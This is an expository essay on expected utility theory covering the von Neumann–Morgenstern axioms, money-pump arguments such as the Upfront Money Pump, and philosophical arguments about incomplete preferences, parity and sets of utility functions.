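# Good reasons an agent might not maximise expected utility

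## What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says

In economics and much of philosophy, expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results are uncertain. It applies to any agent, meaning anything that has preferences and acts on them, such as a person, a firm or perhaps a machine. Each possible result has a number, called its utility. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. According to the theory, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

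Taken by itself, that recommendation looks arbitrary. An average is only one way to summarise a gamble as a number, and a cautious person might care more about the worst case or the spread. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern based the recommendation instead on conditions on preferences, none of which refers to utility. They proved that an agent ranks gambles by expected utility exactly when its preferences meet all of these conditions. The usual modern statement of the theorem has four.

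Anyone who thinks an agent can reasonably not maximise expected utility therefore has to reject at least one of the four axioms or dispute how the options were described. Philosophers and economists have argued against each axiom. Some pairs of goods seem impossible to rank, and some people have good reasons for each comparison they make but end up with circular preferences. Some values seem never to trade off against others. Many people also judge a gamble by its overall distribution of outcomes, which no average of its parts can capture.

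### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses a similar definition. For a walker who wants to stay dry but dislikes carrying an umbrella, "dry, with an umbrella to carry" is an outcome, but "dry" alone is not because it leaves out the umbrella.

A lottery, or gamble, is a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. Lotteries can also be mixed. In the mixture 0.6X + 0.4Y, the agent plays lottery X with probability 0.6 and lottery Y otherwise. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives an example with three outcomes. If X has probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0) and Y has (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the mixture has (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The first probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and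 the other two are calculated the same way.

Only those final probabilities count, so two draws in a row are the same lottery as a single draw with the same overall chances. If an agent enjoys the suspense of a second draw, the outcomes must include that suspense. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this equivalence as a separate fifth condition, the reduction of compound lotteries; other presentations build it into the definition of a lottery, as here. The theorem also takes the probabilities as known. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved a counterpart that derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences.

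The basic relation between lotteries is weak preference. X ≽ Y means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. Three further relations follow from it:

- strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≽ Y, but not Y ≽ X;
- indifference, X ∼ Y: both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X;
- a preferential gap, X ∥ Y: neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X.

Indifference and a preferential gap are easy to confuse, since in both cases the agent has no strict preference. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes them using a sweetening, which makes an option slightly better in one respect and leaves it otherwise the same. An agent who is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten $1 bills will strictly prefer either pot if it gains an eleventh. Someone who has no strict preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar, in which case they have a preferential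 gap. Souring, which makes an option slightly worse, works the same way in reverse.

Gustafsson includes this insensitivity in the definition of a gap. Otherwise, one could relabel every case of indifference as a gap without changing the agent's behaviour, so the distinction between the two would have no practical content.

### The four axioms

In what follows X, Y and Z are any lotteries, and p and q are probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

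- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one as high as the other. In symbols, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. A diner who can compare any two dishes on the menu, ties included, has complete preferences over the menu.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as milk, likes tea at least as much as milk.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change their order. In symbols, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails".
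- *Continuity*: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some mixture is worse. In symbols, there are p and q such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. A pedestrian who crosses the road to pick up a dropped $10 bill accepts a minute chance of death for a modest gain.

The last example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, which uses it to suggest that people would accept a very small risk of death to win $10. Many people think they would refuse any such risk, but they accept one that small when they cross a road.

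The words "if and only if" in the independence axiom rule out some preferences that a one-way version would allow. Suppose the axiom required only that if X ≽ Y, the same weak preference holds between the mixtures. An agent could then strictly prefer having a prize for certain to any gamble on it, but be indifferent between all the gambles, from a 99% chance of the prize down to no chance at all. These preferences satisfy the one-way axiom, but no utility function fits them, because any function that gives the prize more utility than no prize also gives a 99% chance of it more expected utility than a 1% chance. The two-way version excludes this agent, as does the version in terms of strict preference, which Li uses alongside a matching clause for indifference.

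### From the axioms to a utility function

For a finite set of outcomes, the theorem is this. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome o a real number u(o), such that for all lotteries X and Y

X ≽ Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y), where EU(X) = Σ X(o) · u(o).

Here X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The function u is the agent's vNM utility. It is unique up to a positive affine transformation: another function u′ represents the same preferences exactly when u′ = a·u + b for some numbers a > 0 and b. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They differ in their zero and their unit, so calling 20 degrees "twice as hot" as 10 is meaningless, but choosing a zero and a unit fixes every other reading. Li has verified the existence and uniqueness of u in Lean,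 a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

The easy half of the theorem is that an agent who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. Expected utilities are real numbers, so any two can be compared and the ordering is transitive. Mixing X and Y with the same Z multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by the positive factor p, so it preserves their order, as independence requires. Expected utility varies continuously with the probabilities, which gives continuity.

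The other half requires building u from preferences alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this for a traveller with three possible holidays, who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Completeness and transitivity ensure that the outcomes can be ranked in this way, with a best and a worst. We can set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0, though any two numbers would do as long as Cardiff's is higher.

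To find the utility of Bangkok, we compare getting it for certain with a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. By independence, the traveller likes the lottery more as p rises, because some chance of Amsterdam is replaced by a chance of Cardiff. By continuity, the traveller prefers the lottery to Bangkok at some values of p below 1 and prefers Bangkok at some values above 0, so the preference switches at some p in between. At that p the traveller is indifferent. If they strictly preferred the lottery there, then by continuity they would still prefer it at a slightly lower p, so the switch would be lower. Likewise, if they strictly preferred Bangkok there, they would still prefer it at a slightly higher p, so the switch would be higher. If the switch is at p = 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

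That single answer settles the traveller's ranking of every lottery over the three cities. Take two that nobody has asked about:

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.75 |
| Lottery Y | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.70 |

The traveller must prefer X, even though Y carries the smaller risk of Amsterdam. The traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, so by independence we can replace Bangkok with that chance in any larger lottery without changing the ranking. X then becomes a 75% chance of Cardiff and Y a 70% chance, with Amsterdam as the only alternative in both, so the traveller prefers X for its larger chance of the better city. On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between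 that lottery and one that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

Other anchors give the same result. Multiplying each city's score by four and adding one changes the scores from 0, 3/4 and 1 to 1, 4 and 5, which gives X an expected utility of 4.0 and Y one of 3.8. If Amsterdam is instead fixed at 0 and Bangkok at 1, Cardiff must score 4/3, because Bangkok matches a 3/4 chance of Cardiff.

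*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that this method can fail. An agent might rank Bangkok between the other two cities and still prefer it to every lottery with any chance of Amsterdam. No value of p then produces indifference, so the method assigns Bangkok no number. The book offers this as a reply to the worry that the method is circular, because it assumes that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility and then finds that the traveller maximises expected utility. The axioms state exactly what must hold for the method to work.

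### What the numbers measure

People use the word "utility" for several quantities besides vNM utility. The one that assumes the least is ordinal utility, which only ranks sure outcomes. If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, each option can be given a number that matches its place in the ranking. Only the order of the numbers matters. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, the scores 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences as well as 100, 0 and −8 do.

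Numbers that only rank outcomes are useless for choosing between gambles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker facing a 60% chance of rain must decide whether to take an umbrella. Suppose being dry and unencumbered has utility 10, being dry with an umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now better, with expected utility 4.4 against 4 for taking it. A walker with the second set of utilities would accept a higher risk of getting wet for the chance of an unencumbered walk, and only preferences over lotteries reveal this difference.

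Because vNM utility is different from money, an agent can turn down a bet with a favourable average payoff and still maximise expected utility. A gamble with a 20% chance of £1,000 and otherwise nothing pays £200 on average, yet many people would prefer £100 for certain. That choice fits the theorem if, for example, £0, £100 and £1,000 have utilities 0, 1 and 4, since the gamble then has an expected utility of 0.8 and the certain £100 has a utility of 1.

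It is harder to distinguish vNM utility from a felt quantity of value. The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, whereas the vNM function represents only preferences. Two travellers may rank the three cities in the same order and have the same crossover at 3/4, even though one would love to visit Cardiff and the other considers it merely the least bad option. The theorem gives no basis for adding or comparing their utilities. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* points out that an agent cannot sacrifice its own vNM utility for someone else's sake, because the function already includes whatever weight the agent gives to other people. A parent who gives up a holiday to pay for a child's schooling is maximising vNM utility, even if the parent ends up less comfortable.

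The same caution applies within one person. A traveller's 3/4 for Bangkok might reflect a liking for Bangkok nearly as strong as the liking for Cardiff, or a much weaker liking together with a dread of gambling on Amsterdam. Both give the same crossover, so we cannot tell from preferences over these lotteries which is true.

### Representation, calculation and obligation

Saying that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility describes the pattern of its preferences, not how it arrives at them. The traveller might consult a stored list, follow habit or go by instinct; if the resulting preferences satisfy the axioms, the function u exists. A commenter on the online article *Expected utility agent* warns that people easily slide from "can be viewed as" an expected utility maximiser to "is" one, and that much of the force of calling something a maximiser comes from assumptions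 about its inner workings that no theorem supplies. The *Decision Theory* article on Encyclopedia.com similarly says that expected utility is a standard for assessing the results of decision procedures and need not be the procedure itself. Conversely, a program that does calculate expected utilities, but with rounding errors or inconsistent estimates, can make choices that violate the axioms.

The theorem also contains no claim about what happens to agents who break its conditions. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that exploitation is not part of the theorem. Such agents may be open to a money pump, a series of offers that leads them to pay for what they could have kept for free, but the arguments for this are separate and have their own premises.

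The theorem also does not establish that anyone is rationally required to satisfy the axioms. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says that deriving a norm from the mathematics requires two premises. The first is that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, and the second is that the function u is the agent's true utility, a real measure of how strongly it wants each outcome. The theorem supplies only the link between these premises, so someone can accept the proof and deny either one.

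The axioms are necessary as well as sufficient for a vNM utility function, so an agent that violates even one of them has no such function. How much structure the agent's preferences still have depends on which axiom fails, assuming the others hold as far as they can.

| Axiom that fails | What the agent's preferences no longer have | What can take its place |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any single utility function, even an ordinal one: two real numbers always stand in order, so they cannot express a gap | A set of utility functions, with a preference only where all of them agree |
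| Transitivity | Any scoring of options one by one, since "greater than or equal to" is itself transitive | A separate comparison for each pair of options |
| Independence | A value for each lottery that is the probability-weighted average of fixed outcome utilities | One number for the lottery as a whole, reached by some other rule |
| Continuity | A single real number for each lottery that matches the agent's ranking | An ordered list of expected utilities, in which a later entry counts only when the earlier ones tie exactly |

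## The case that every rational agent maximises expected utility

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not explain why anyone should satisfy its axioms. Many defenders of expected utility find the axioms compelling as soon as they see what each one forbids. Others add that, in some possible situation, an agent who violates them would knowingly pay for something it could have kept for free.

### The appeal of the axioms

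Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, imagines God asking someone which of two possible worlds to create. If the person will not choose, God's dog decides. Someone who is indifferent loses nothing by this, but someone who refuses to rank the worlds or call them equally good lets the dog make a decision that matters to them. Carlsmith thinks this person gives up influence needlessly, and he sees that as a reason to want complete preferences.

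Someone with circular preferences prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If all three are available, then whichever one they choose, they would prefer another. Carlsmith defends continuity by arguing, as in the example of the pedestrian who crosses a road for $10, that a risk of death can be small enough to be worth taking for a modest gain.

The reason for independence is that only one branch of a lottery will happen. Someone who prefers tea to coffee might have to choose between "tea on heads, water on tails" and "coffee on heads, water on tails". If the coin lands tails, they get water either way. If it lands heads, the first lottery gives them tea and the second gives them coffee. The first lottery is therefore never worse and sometimes better, however they feel about water.

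Someone who prefers tea to coffee might still prefer coffee with a croissant to tea with a croissant, because the croissant affects how much they enjoy the drink. The prizes on heads and tails cannot affect each other in this way, because the person never receives both. If the drinker would enjoy the water on tails less after missing out on tea, defenders of independence say that this disappointment belongs in the description of the outcome. The two gambles then have different outcomes on tails, so the axiom does not apply to them.

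Independence also keeps choices made before the coin lands consistent with those made afterwards. Suppose the drinker can order in advance what to have if the coin lands heads. It would be odd to order coffee knowing that they would want to switch to tea once heads came up.

### Why a simple money pump fails

To people who do not share these intuitions, defenders of expected utility offer money pumps instead. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a version of the first published example, which the philosopher Donald Davidson and two colleagues introduced in 1955. A dean has three contracts for a job candidate:

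- A: full professor at $5,000 a year;
- B: associate professor at $5,500;
- C: assistant professor at $6,000.

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the better title costs only $500. But they prefer C to A, because $1,000 matters more to them than the title.

The candidate starts with contract A. The dean offers to swap it for C, then C for B, and then B for A−, which is contract A less a $20 fee. The candidate still prefers A− to B, so if they look at each offer by itself, they accept all three. They end up with the contract they started with and $20 less.

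This does not yet show that the candidate is irrational. If the dean knows what is coming and the candidate does not, the loss may reflect only the candidate's ignorance. A candidate who does know can avoid the loss by backward induction, which means predicting their choice at the last step, using that prediction to choose at the step before, and so on back to the start.

At the third offer, the candidate would swap B for A−, so accepting the second offer would leave them with A−. They would refuse it because they prefer to keep C. Accepting the first offer therefore leaves them with C, which they prefer to A, so they accept it and refuse the second. They end up with C and never pay a fee.

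### The Upfront Money Pump

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a series of offers that defeats this strategy by putting the fee first. The candidate again holds contract A and knows the whole series. The dean first offers to end the dealings for $20, which would leave the candidate with A−. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B. If they refuse again, the dean offers to swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the dealings, and a candidate who refuses all three keeps A for free.

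Backward induction now goes from the third offer to the first:

| Offer | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to | The candidate's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | Accept, since C ≻ A |
| Second | B | C, through the third offer | Accept, since B ≻ C |
| First | A− | B, through the second offer | Accept, since A− ≻ B |

The candidate pays $20 to keep a contract that was already theirs. They can see that refusing three offers would have kept it for free, but also that they would accept the later ones.

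Backward induction has a known weakness: it relies on predictions about situations that a rational agent would never reach. A candidate who got as far as the third offer would already have made a mistake, and might reasonably doubt that they would choose well from then on. This doubt undermines an earlier pump by Rabinowicz, in which the exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses. The upfront version avoids the problem because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealings. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need to assume only that the candidate remains rational, and expects to, as long as all their choices so far have been rational.

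The proof assumes, for contradiction, that refusing the first offer is rational. The candidate then reaches the second offer still rational and still trusting their own judgement. If they refused it, they would expect to end up with C at the third offer when they could have had B, which is irrational. They must therefore accept B. But then refusing the first offer means getting B when they could have had A−, which is also irrational. A rational candidate with these preferences therefore cannot refuse the first offer.

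The same method works for cycles of any length, and the fee can be very large. Suppose that each preference in the cycle would survive an extra cost of one cent. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a longer series of offers that begins with A for $1,000,000.02. If the candidate refuses, the next offer is B for $1,000,000.01, then C for one cent less, and so on until the last offer, C for one cent. The candidate would accept that last offer because they prefer it to keeping A for free. They would also accept each earlier offer because they prefer it to the next one, so they accept the first and pay over a million dollars.

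### The premises of the argument

The main premise is that it is irrational to knowingly give up money, or anything else one cares about, for what one could keep for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* also assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up at least a little to get it. Without this second assumption, an agent could escape every money pump by never being willing to give up anything for what it prefers.

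The premise covers paying, but not every missed gain. An agent might face an endless series of offers, each of which adds some money to what it already has. It can stop at any point and keep the money, but if it never stops, it must give everything back and pay a fee. Wherever it stops, it would have gained more by stopping one offer later. Even an agent that maximises expected utility misses a gain here, but it can avoid the fee by stopping. Gustafsson therefore treats only exploitation as a sign of irrationality.

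A second premise, decision-tree separability, is that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what can still happen from there. At the third offer only A and C are left, so the candidate should take C, whatever they turned down earlier. Gustafsson compares refusing C because of an earlier offer to letting a sunk cost influence a decision. Supporters of resolute choice reject this premise, since they would carry out an earlier plan even where they would choose differently if deciding afresh.

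Most people will never meet a dean like this one, so *Money-Pump Arguments* adds a third premise: if certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. The idea is that an agent's rationality should not depend on luck. A candidate whom nobody ever exploits has the same preferences as one who pays the dean $20, so if those preferences are at fault in one case, they are at fault in both.

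This premise also limits what the argument can prove. Gustafsson's argument concerns only whether cyclic preferences are rational, not whether they are likely to have bad effects. Gustafsson therefore dismisses as irrelevant the philosopher Derek Parfit's objection that such preferences may also have good effects. An agent that cares only about its actual losses would still want to know how often such offers occur.

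Other critics point out that paying the fee is the best the candidate can do, since at the first offer they cannot commit to refusing the later ones. Gustafsson agrees that paying makes sense given the candidate's preferences, but faults the preferences, because they are why the candidate cannot count on keeping A. The candidate could also escape by dropping one of the three preferences, but an agent that has to change its preferences to avoid exploitation has conceded that they were at fault.

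*Money-Pump Arguments* then constructs money pumps against preferential gaps and violations of independence. For continuity it offers only an argument that comes close to a money pump. The argument for completeness does not assume the other axioms, but the one for transitivity assumes completeness, the one for full independence assumes both, and the one for continuity assumes all three. An objection to the argument for completeness would therefore weaken much of the rest of the case. The pump against cycles of strict preference would survive, since it does not require complete preferences.

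The theorem and the pumps combine into an argument that an agent that does not maximise expected utility violates an axiom, and so could end up paying for nothing. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, doubts that this argument works in general if agents may care about anything at all. The Upfront Money Pump requires contract A to be the same outcome at each offer. It is not the same outcome for a candidate who cares about which offers they have refused, so the situation may be impossible to set up.

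Schwarz suggests testing decision rules on an agent that cares only about having as much money as possible. A rule that leads this agent to an avoidable loss is a bad rule for it. If a single rule connects beliefs, desires and choices for all agents, a rule that is bad for this agent is bad for everyone. Schwarz thinks maximising expected utility is plausibly the simplest rule that passes this test. The proposal is only a sketch, and it would not persuade someone who thinks that agents with different goals should follow different rules.

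### Ranking everything with a finite mind

Completeness seems to require too much of any real agent. Just 1,000 outcomes give 499,500 pairs to compare, and there are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, so no person or machine could store a ranking for every pair of lotteries.

Gustafsson answers that a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. A calculator uses a short method to produce each sum when someone asks for it, rather than storing the sum of every pair of numbers. Similarly, an agent can have complete preferences if it has a method that would rank any two options it considered.

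On this view, an agent has a preferential gap between two options only if, on comparing them, it would find neither at least as good as the other. Not having compared them yet is not enough. The calculator analogy therefore resolves the worry about storage, but it is no reason to think that every comparison would produce a ranking.

A reader of Schwarz's essay raised a separate problem, citing a finding that no general method can quickly compute which option has the highest expected utility in every situation. Schwarz replied that the argument defends maximising expected utility only as an ideal.

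### The long run and the single gamble

A more familiar argument for expected utility appeals to repetition. Carlsmith compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000, which saves ten lives on average. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent trials almost certainly comes close to the expected value. Someone who took the gamble 10,000 times would almost certainly win between 70 and 130 times and so save at least 70,000 people, compared with 10,000 if they always took the certain option.

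The argument does not apply to someone who faces the choice once, since they have a 99% chance of saving nobody. Carlsmith points out that many important decisions are like this. People choose a career only a few times, and someone who spends theirs trying to prevent an unlikely catastrophe will probably make no difference. Pooling the choices of many people does not always help, because their outcomes may be correlated. If there is a 5% chance that an asteroid is heading for Earth, there is a 95% chance that all the work on deflecting it will prove unnecessary.

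Repetition also favours the option that saves the most lives on average, and, as with money, that option need not have the highest expected vNM utility.

For a single large gamble, Carlsmith relies on independence instead. Suppose someone is always indifferent between saving a number of people for certain and tossing a coin to save twice as many or nobody. They are then indifferent between saving one person and a coin toss for two, and by independence they can replace the two with a coin toss for four and remain indifferent. Repeating this until there are seven tosses gives about a 0.8% chance of saving 128 people, which they value the same as saving one for certain. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 has a higher chance of success and would save more people, so they should prefer it to saving one for certain.

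Carlsmith also considers the choice from the point of view of the people in danger. If 1,000 people are drowning and the certain option saves one of them at random, each has a 0.1% chance of living. The gamble gives each a 1% chance, so they would all want the rescuer to take it. This argument does not require anyone to accept double-or-nothing bets. But it assumes that the rescuer should care only about each person's chances, and someone who also cares about the 99% chance that everyone drowns can reject that assumption.

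If there is always a larger prize that makes another coin toss in the series worth taking, an agent should give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Carlsmith regards this as a warning sign and is inclined to put an upper limit on utility, so that a larger prize cannot always make up for a smaller chance of winning it.

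## When two outcomes cannot be ranked

Completeness requires an agent to rank any two options or to regard them as equally good. The mathematician Robert Aumann, whom Duarte (2026) quotes in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. He thought none of the axioms describes real people accurately, but completeness was the one he found hard to accept even as an ideal.

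If Aumann was right, a rational agent's preferences may form only a partial order, which is transitive but leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. No single utility function fully represents these preferences, but the agent can still reject many options as worse than others, and much of the mathematics of expected utility still applies.

### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa introduced the main argument against completeness in 1974, and Joseph Raz later gave ethicists an influential version about value. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reject its conclusion but set out its steps carefully. They use an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, in which someone compares a career as a clarinettist with a career as a lawyer. For preferences, the argument starts from three claims about this person:

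1. They do not prefer either career to the other.
2. They prefer the clarinet career with an extra $10 in salary to the same career without it.
3. They do not prefer the clarinet career with the extra $10 to the legal career.

Suppose the person were indifferent between the two original careers. They prefer the better-paid clarinet career to the original clarinet career, so by transitivity they would also prefer it to the legal career. That contradicts the third claim, so they are not indifferent. Since they also do not prefer either career to the other, they have a preferential gap.

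The argument relies on transitivity, but the same attitudes can be described differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we could define indifference as the absence of a strict preference, which makes completeness true by definition. The person is then indifferent between law and each version of the clarinet career but prefers one version to the other, so their indifference is not transitive. Either way, they violate one of the first two axioms.

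An agent who cannot rank two outcomes may still come to prefer one if it improves enough. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks and loves them for different reasons. She has no preference about whether to trade two marbles for four matchsticks, and still has none when offered a fifth matchstick. But she would happily give up one matchstick for a hundred marbles. She knows that both goods matter and that each can outweigh the other, but she has no exact rate at which to exchange them.

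### Why a ranking might be missing

The most common explanation of gaps in a ranking is a missing exchange rate, like Mira's. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) uses Chang's term "hard choices" for cases where someone prefers each option in some respects but has no settled way to trade these off. Philosophers who believe in several basic values go further and say there may be no correct rate to find. Derek Parfit, for example, thought there may be no precise truth about which of two painful ordeals is worse when one is longer and the other more intense.

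Raz took such options to be incomparable, but Chang (1997) argues in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* that things of value are never incomparable, and that there are more ways to compare them than people usually suppose. In later work she defends a fourth relation, parity, alongside better, worse and equally good. In one of her models, each pair of options has a set of permissible judgements about how much better the first is than the second. If all the judgements are positive, the first option is better, and if the only one is zero, the two are equally good. If some are positive and some negative, the options are on a par. They are incomparable only if the set is empty.

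Parity and incomparability concern value, whereas completeness is a condition on an agent's preferences. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody (2021) therefore uses a separate word, ambivalence, for the agent's state of mind. Someone can be ambivalent between two careers without having any belief about whether the careers are on a par.

Gaps can also arise when only one good is at stake, if the agent's beliefs are imprecise. Evidence does not always support an exact probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag, and it is unclear what probability to give to the next item being toothpaste. The economist Truman Bewley modelled such an agent as having a set of probability distributions instead of one. This agent ranks one option at least as high as another only if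 the first has at least as high an expected utility on every distribution in the set (Nakamura and Yanagita, *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, 2025).

Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn is worth $33.33 on average. A bet that pays $100 on black is worth anything from nothing to $66.67, depending on how many balls are black. An agent with Bewley preferences who cares only about average winnings cannot rank the two bets. Raising the prize for red to $101 makes that bet worth $33.67, but the agent still cannot rank them. Most people say they would rather bet on red, so Bewley's model does not describe their choices here.

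Nakamura and Yanagita contrast Bewley preferences with "justifiable" preferences, which need only one distribution to support a ranking. Justifiable preferences are complete but not transitive. In the urn example, the agent would rank $100 on red at least as high as $100 on black, because there might be no black balls. It would also rank $100 on black at least as high as $101 on red, because there might be sixty black balls. But it would not rank $100 on red at least as high as $101 on red.

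### Ignorance, vagueness and full comparability

Some philosophers accept that people hesitate in these cases but deny that a ranking is missing. The person may not know which career they prefer, or which is better. They can then treat this like any other uncertainty and maximise expected utility. If they think it equally likely that law is better by ten units and that music is better by ten units, the two careers tie, and an extra $10 added to either one breaks the tie. On this view, a person who still has no preference after the raise has not fully worked out what their uncertainty implies.

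Some choices are probably hard because the agent has a preference but doesn't know what it is. Lederman doubts that this explains all hard choices, because at least some people seem to have no hidden preference that more thought or psychoanalysis would reveal.

Alternatively, "better" may be vague. Just as there may be no definite point at which a man losing his hair becomes bald, there may be no definite salary at which the clarinet career becomes better than the legal one. On this view, one of the three standard relations holds between the careers, but it is indeterminate which. The small-improvement argument then fails at its first step, because it is not definitely true that neither career is better.

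The philosopher John Broome argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. His argument relies on the principle that if y is not better than x, and it is not definitely false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Broome applies this principle to all comparatives, and Dorr and colleagues reply with a counterexample about weight. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue and has reached a point where it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze, without the crown, is not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By Broome's principle, the statue is heavier. The same reasoning shows that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue's weight would then lie strictly between its weight without the crown and its weight with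 it, which cannot be right.

Dorr and colleagues nevertheless agree with Broome that everything is comparable, and argue for this from language. The inference "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's" seems valid, but if the two papers were incomparable, its premise would be true and its conclusion false. The inference seems equally good with "beautiful", "interesting" or an invented adjective, so Dorr and colleagues conclude that full comparability is part of the logic of comparative words.

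Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl's case for comparability also uses a principle called Strong Monotonicity, under which anything good is better than anything that is not good. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to the arguments based on this principle. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl draw further controversial conclusions from comparability and acknowledge that opponents may see these as more reasons to reject it.

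Even if the linguistic argument succeeds, it does not directly show that preferences must be complete. It concerns which comparisons are true, and an agent may lack a preference between two careers even though one is better. But Lederman argues that an agent who knows that neither option is better and that they are not equally good has a compelling reason to reject advice to form a preference. This also answers Carlsmith's complaint that someone who refuses to rank two worlds lets God's dog decide something important. If there is no truth about which world is better, the person's choice would have no more basis in the worlds' value than the dog's. This defence of incomplete preferences is unavailable if every pair of options has a true ranking.

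### Several utility functions that must agree

An agent that cannot rank some outcomes can still satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. In 1962 Aumann proved that such preferences have a one-way utility function. If the agent prefers X to Y, X has a higher expected utility, and if it is indifferent, the two are equal. But X may also have a higher expected utility when the agent cannot rank the two. An agent that maximised this function would never choose an option it considers worse than another available one, but the function does not show which pairs the agent cannot rank.

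A set of utility functions can record the gaps as well. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that for preferences over lotteries that satisfy the remaining axioms, there is a set U of utility functions such that

X ≽ Y if and only if EUᵤ(X) ≥ EUᵤ(Y) for every u in U.

The agent strictly prefers X to Y if every function ranks X at least as high as Y and at least one ranks it higher. If some functions rank X higher and others rank Y higher, the agent has a gap between X and Y. Dubra and colleagues assume that the prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite set of prizes does. Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. For example, adding the average of two functions already in the set doesn't change the preferences, because the average agrees with both functions whenever they agree with each other.

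In *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, Aryal (2025) constructs such a set from the exchanges an agent welcomes, without using lotteries. A utility function belongs to the set if it gives every welcome exchange a value of at least zero.

Suppose the person choosing a career has two utility functions. The first, u₁, gives more weight to pay, and the second, u₂, gives more weight to fulfilment. A rise in pay increases utility on both.

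| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A: a legal career | 1 | 0 |
| A+: the same career with a small raise | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| B: a career as a clarinettist | 0 | 1 |
| C: a job managing an orchestra | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A coin toss between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, so the person prefers A+ to A. The person has a gap between A and B, because u₁ favours A and u₂ favours B. The functions disagree about A+ and B in the same way, so the example has the structure of the small-improvement argument. The person also has a gap between A and C, and between B and C. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 on both functions, so the person prefers it to C, even though they do not prefer either of its possible results to C.

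### Choosing from a menu

A partial order does not by itself determine what to choose when no option is best. Suppose the menu contains A, B and C, with no coin toss. Under Aumann's rule, the agent may choose any option as long as it prefers no other option on the menu to that one. A, B and C are unranked against each other, so all three are permissible.

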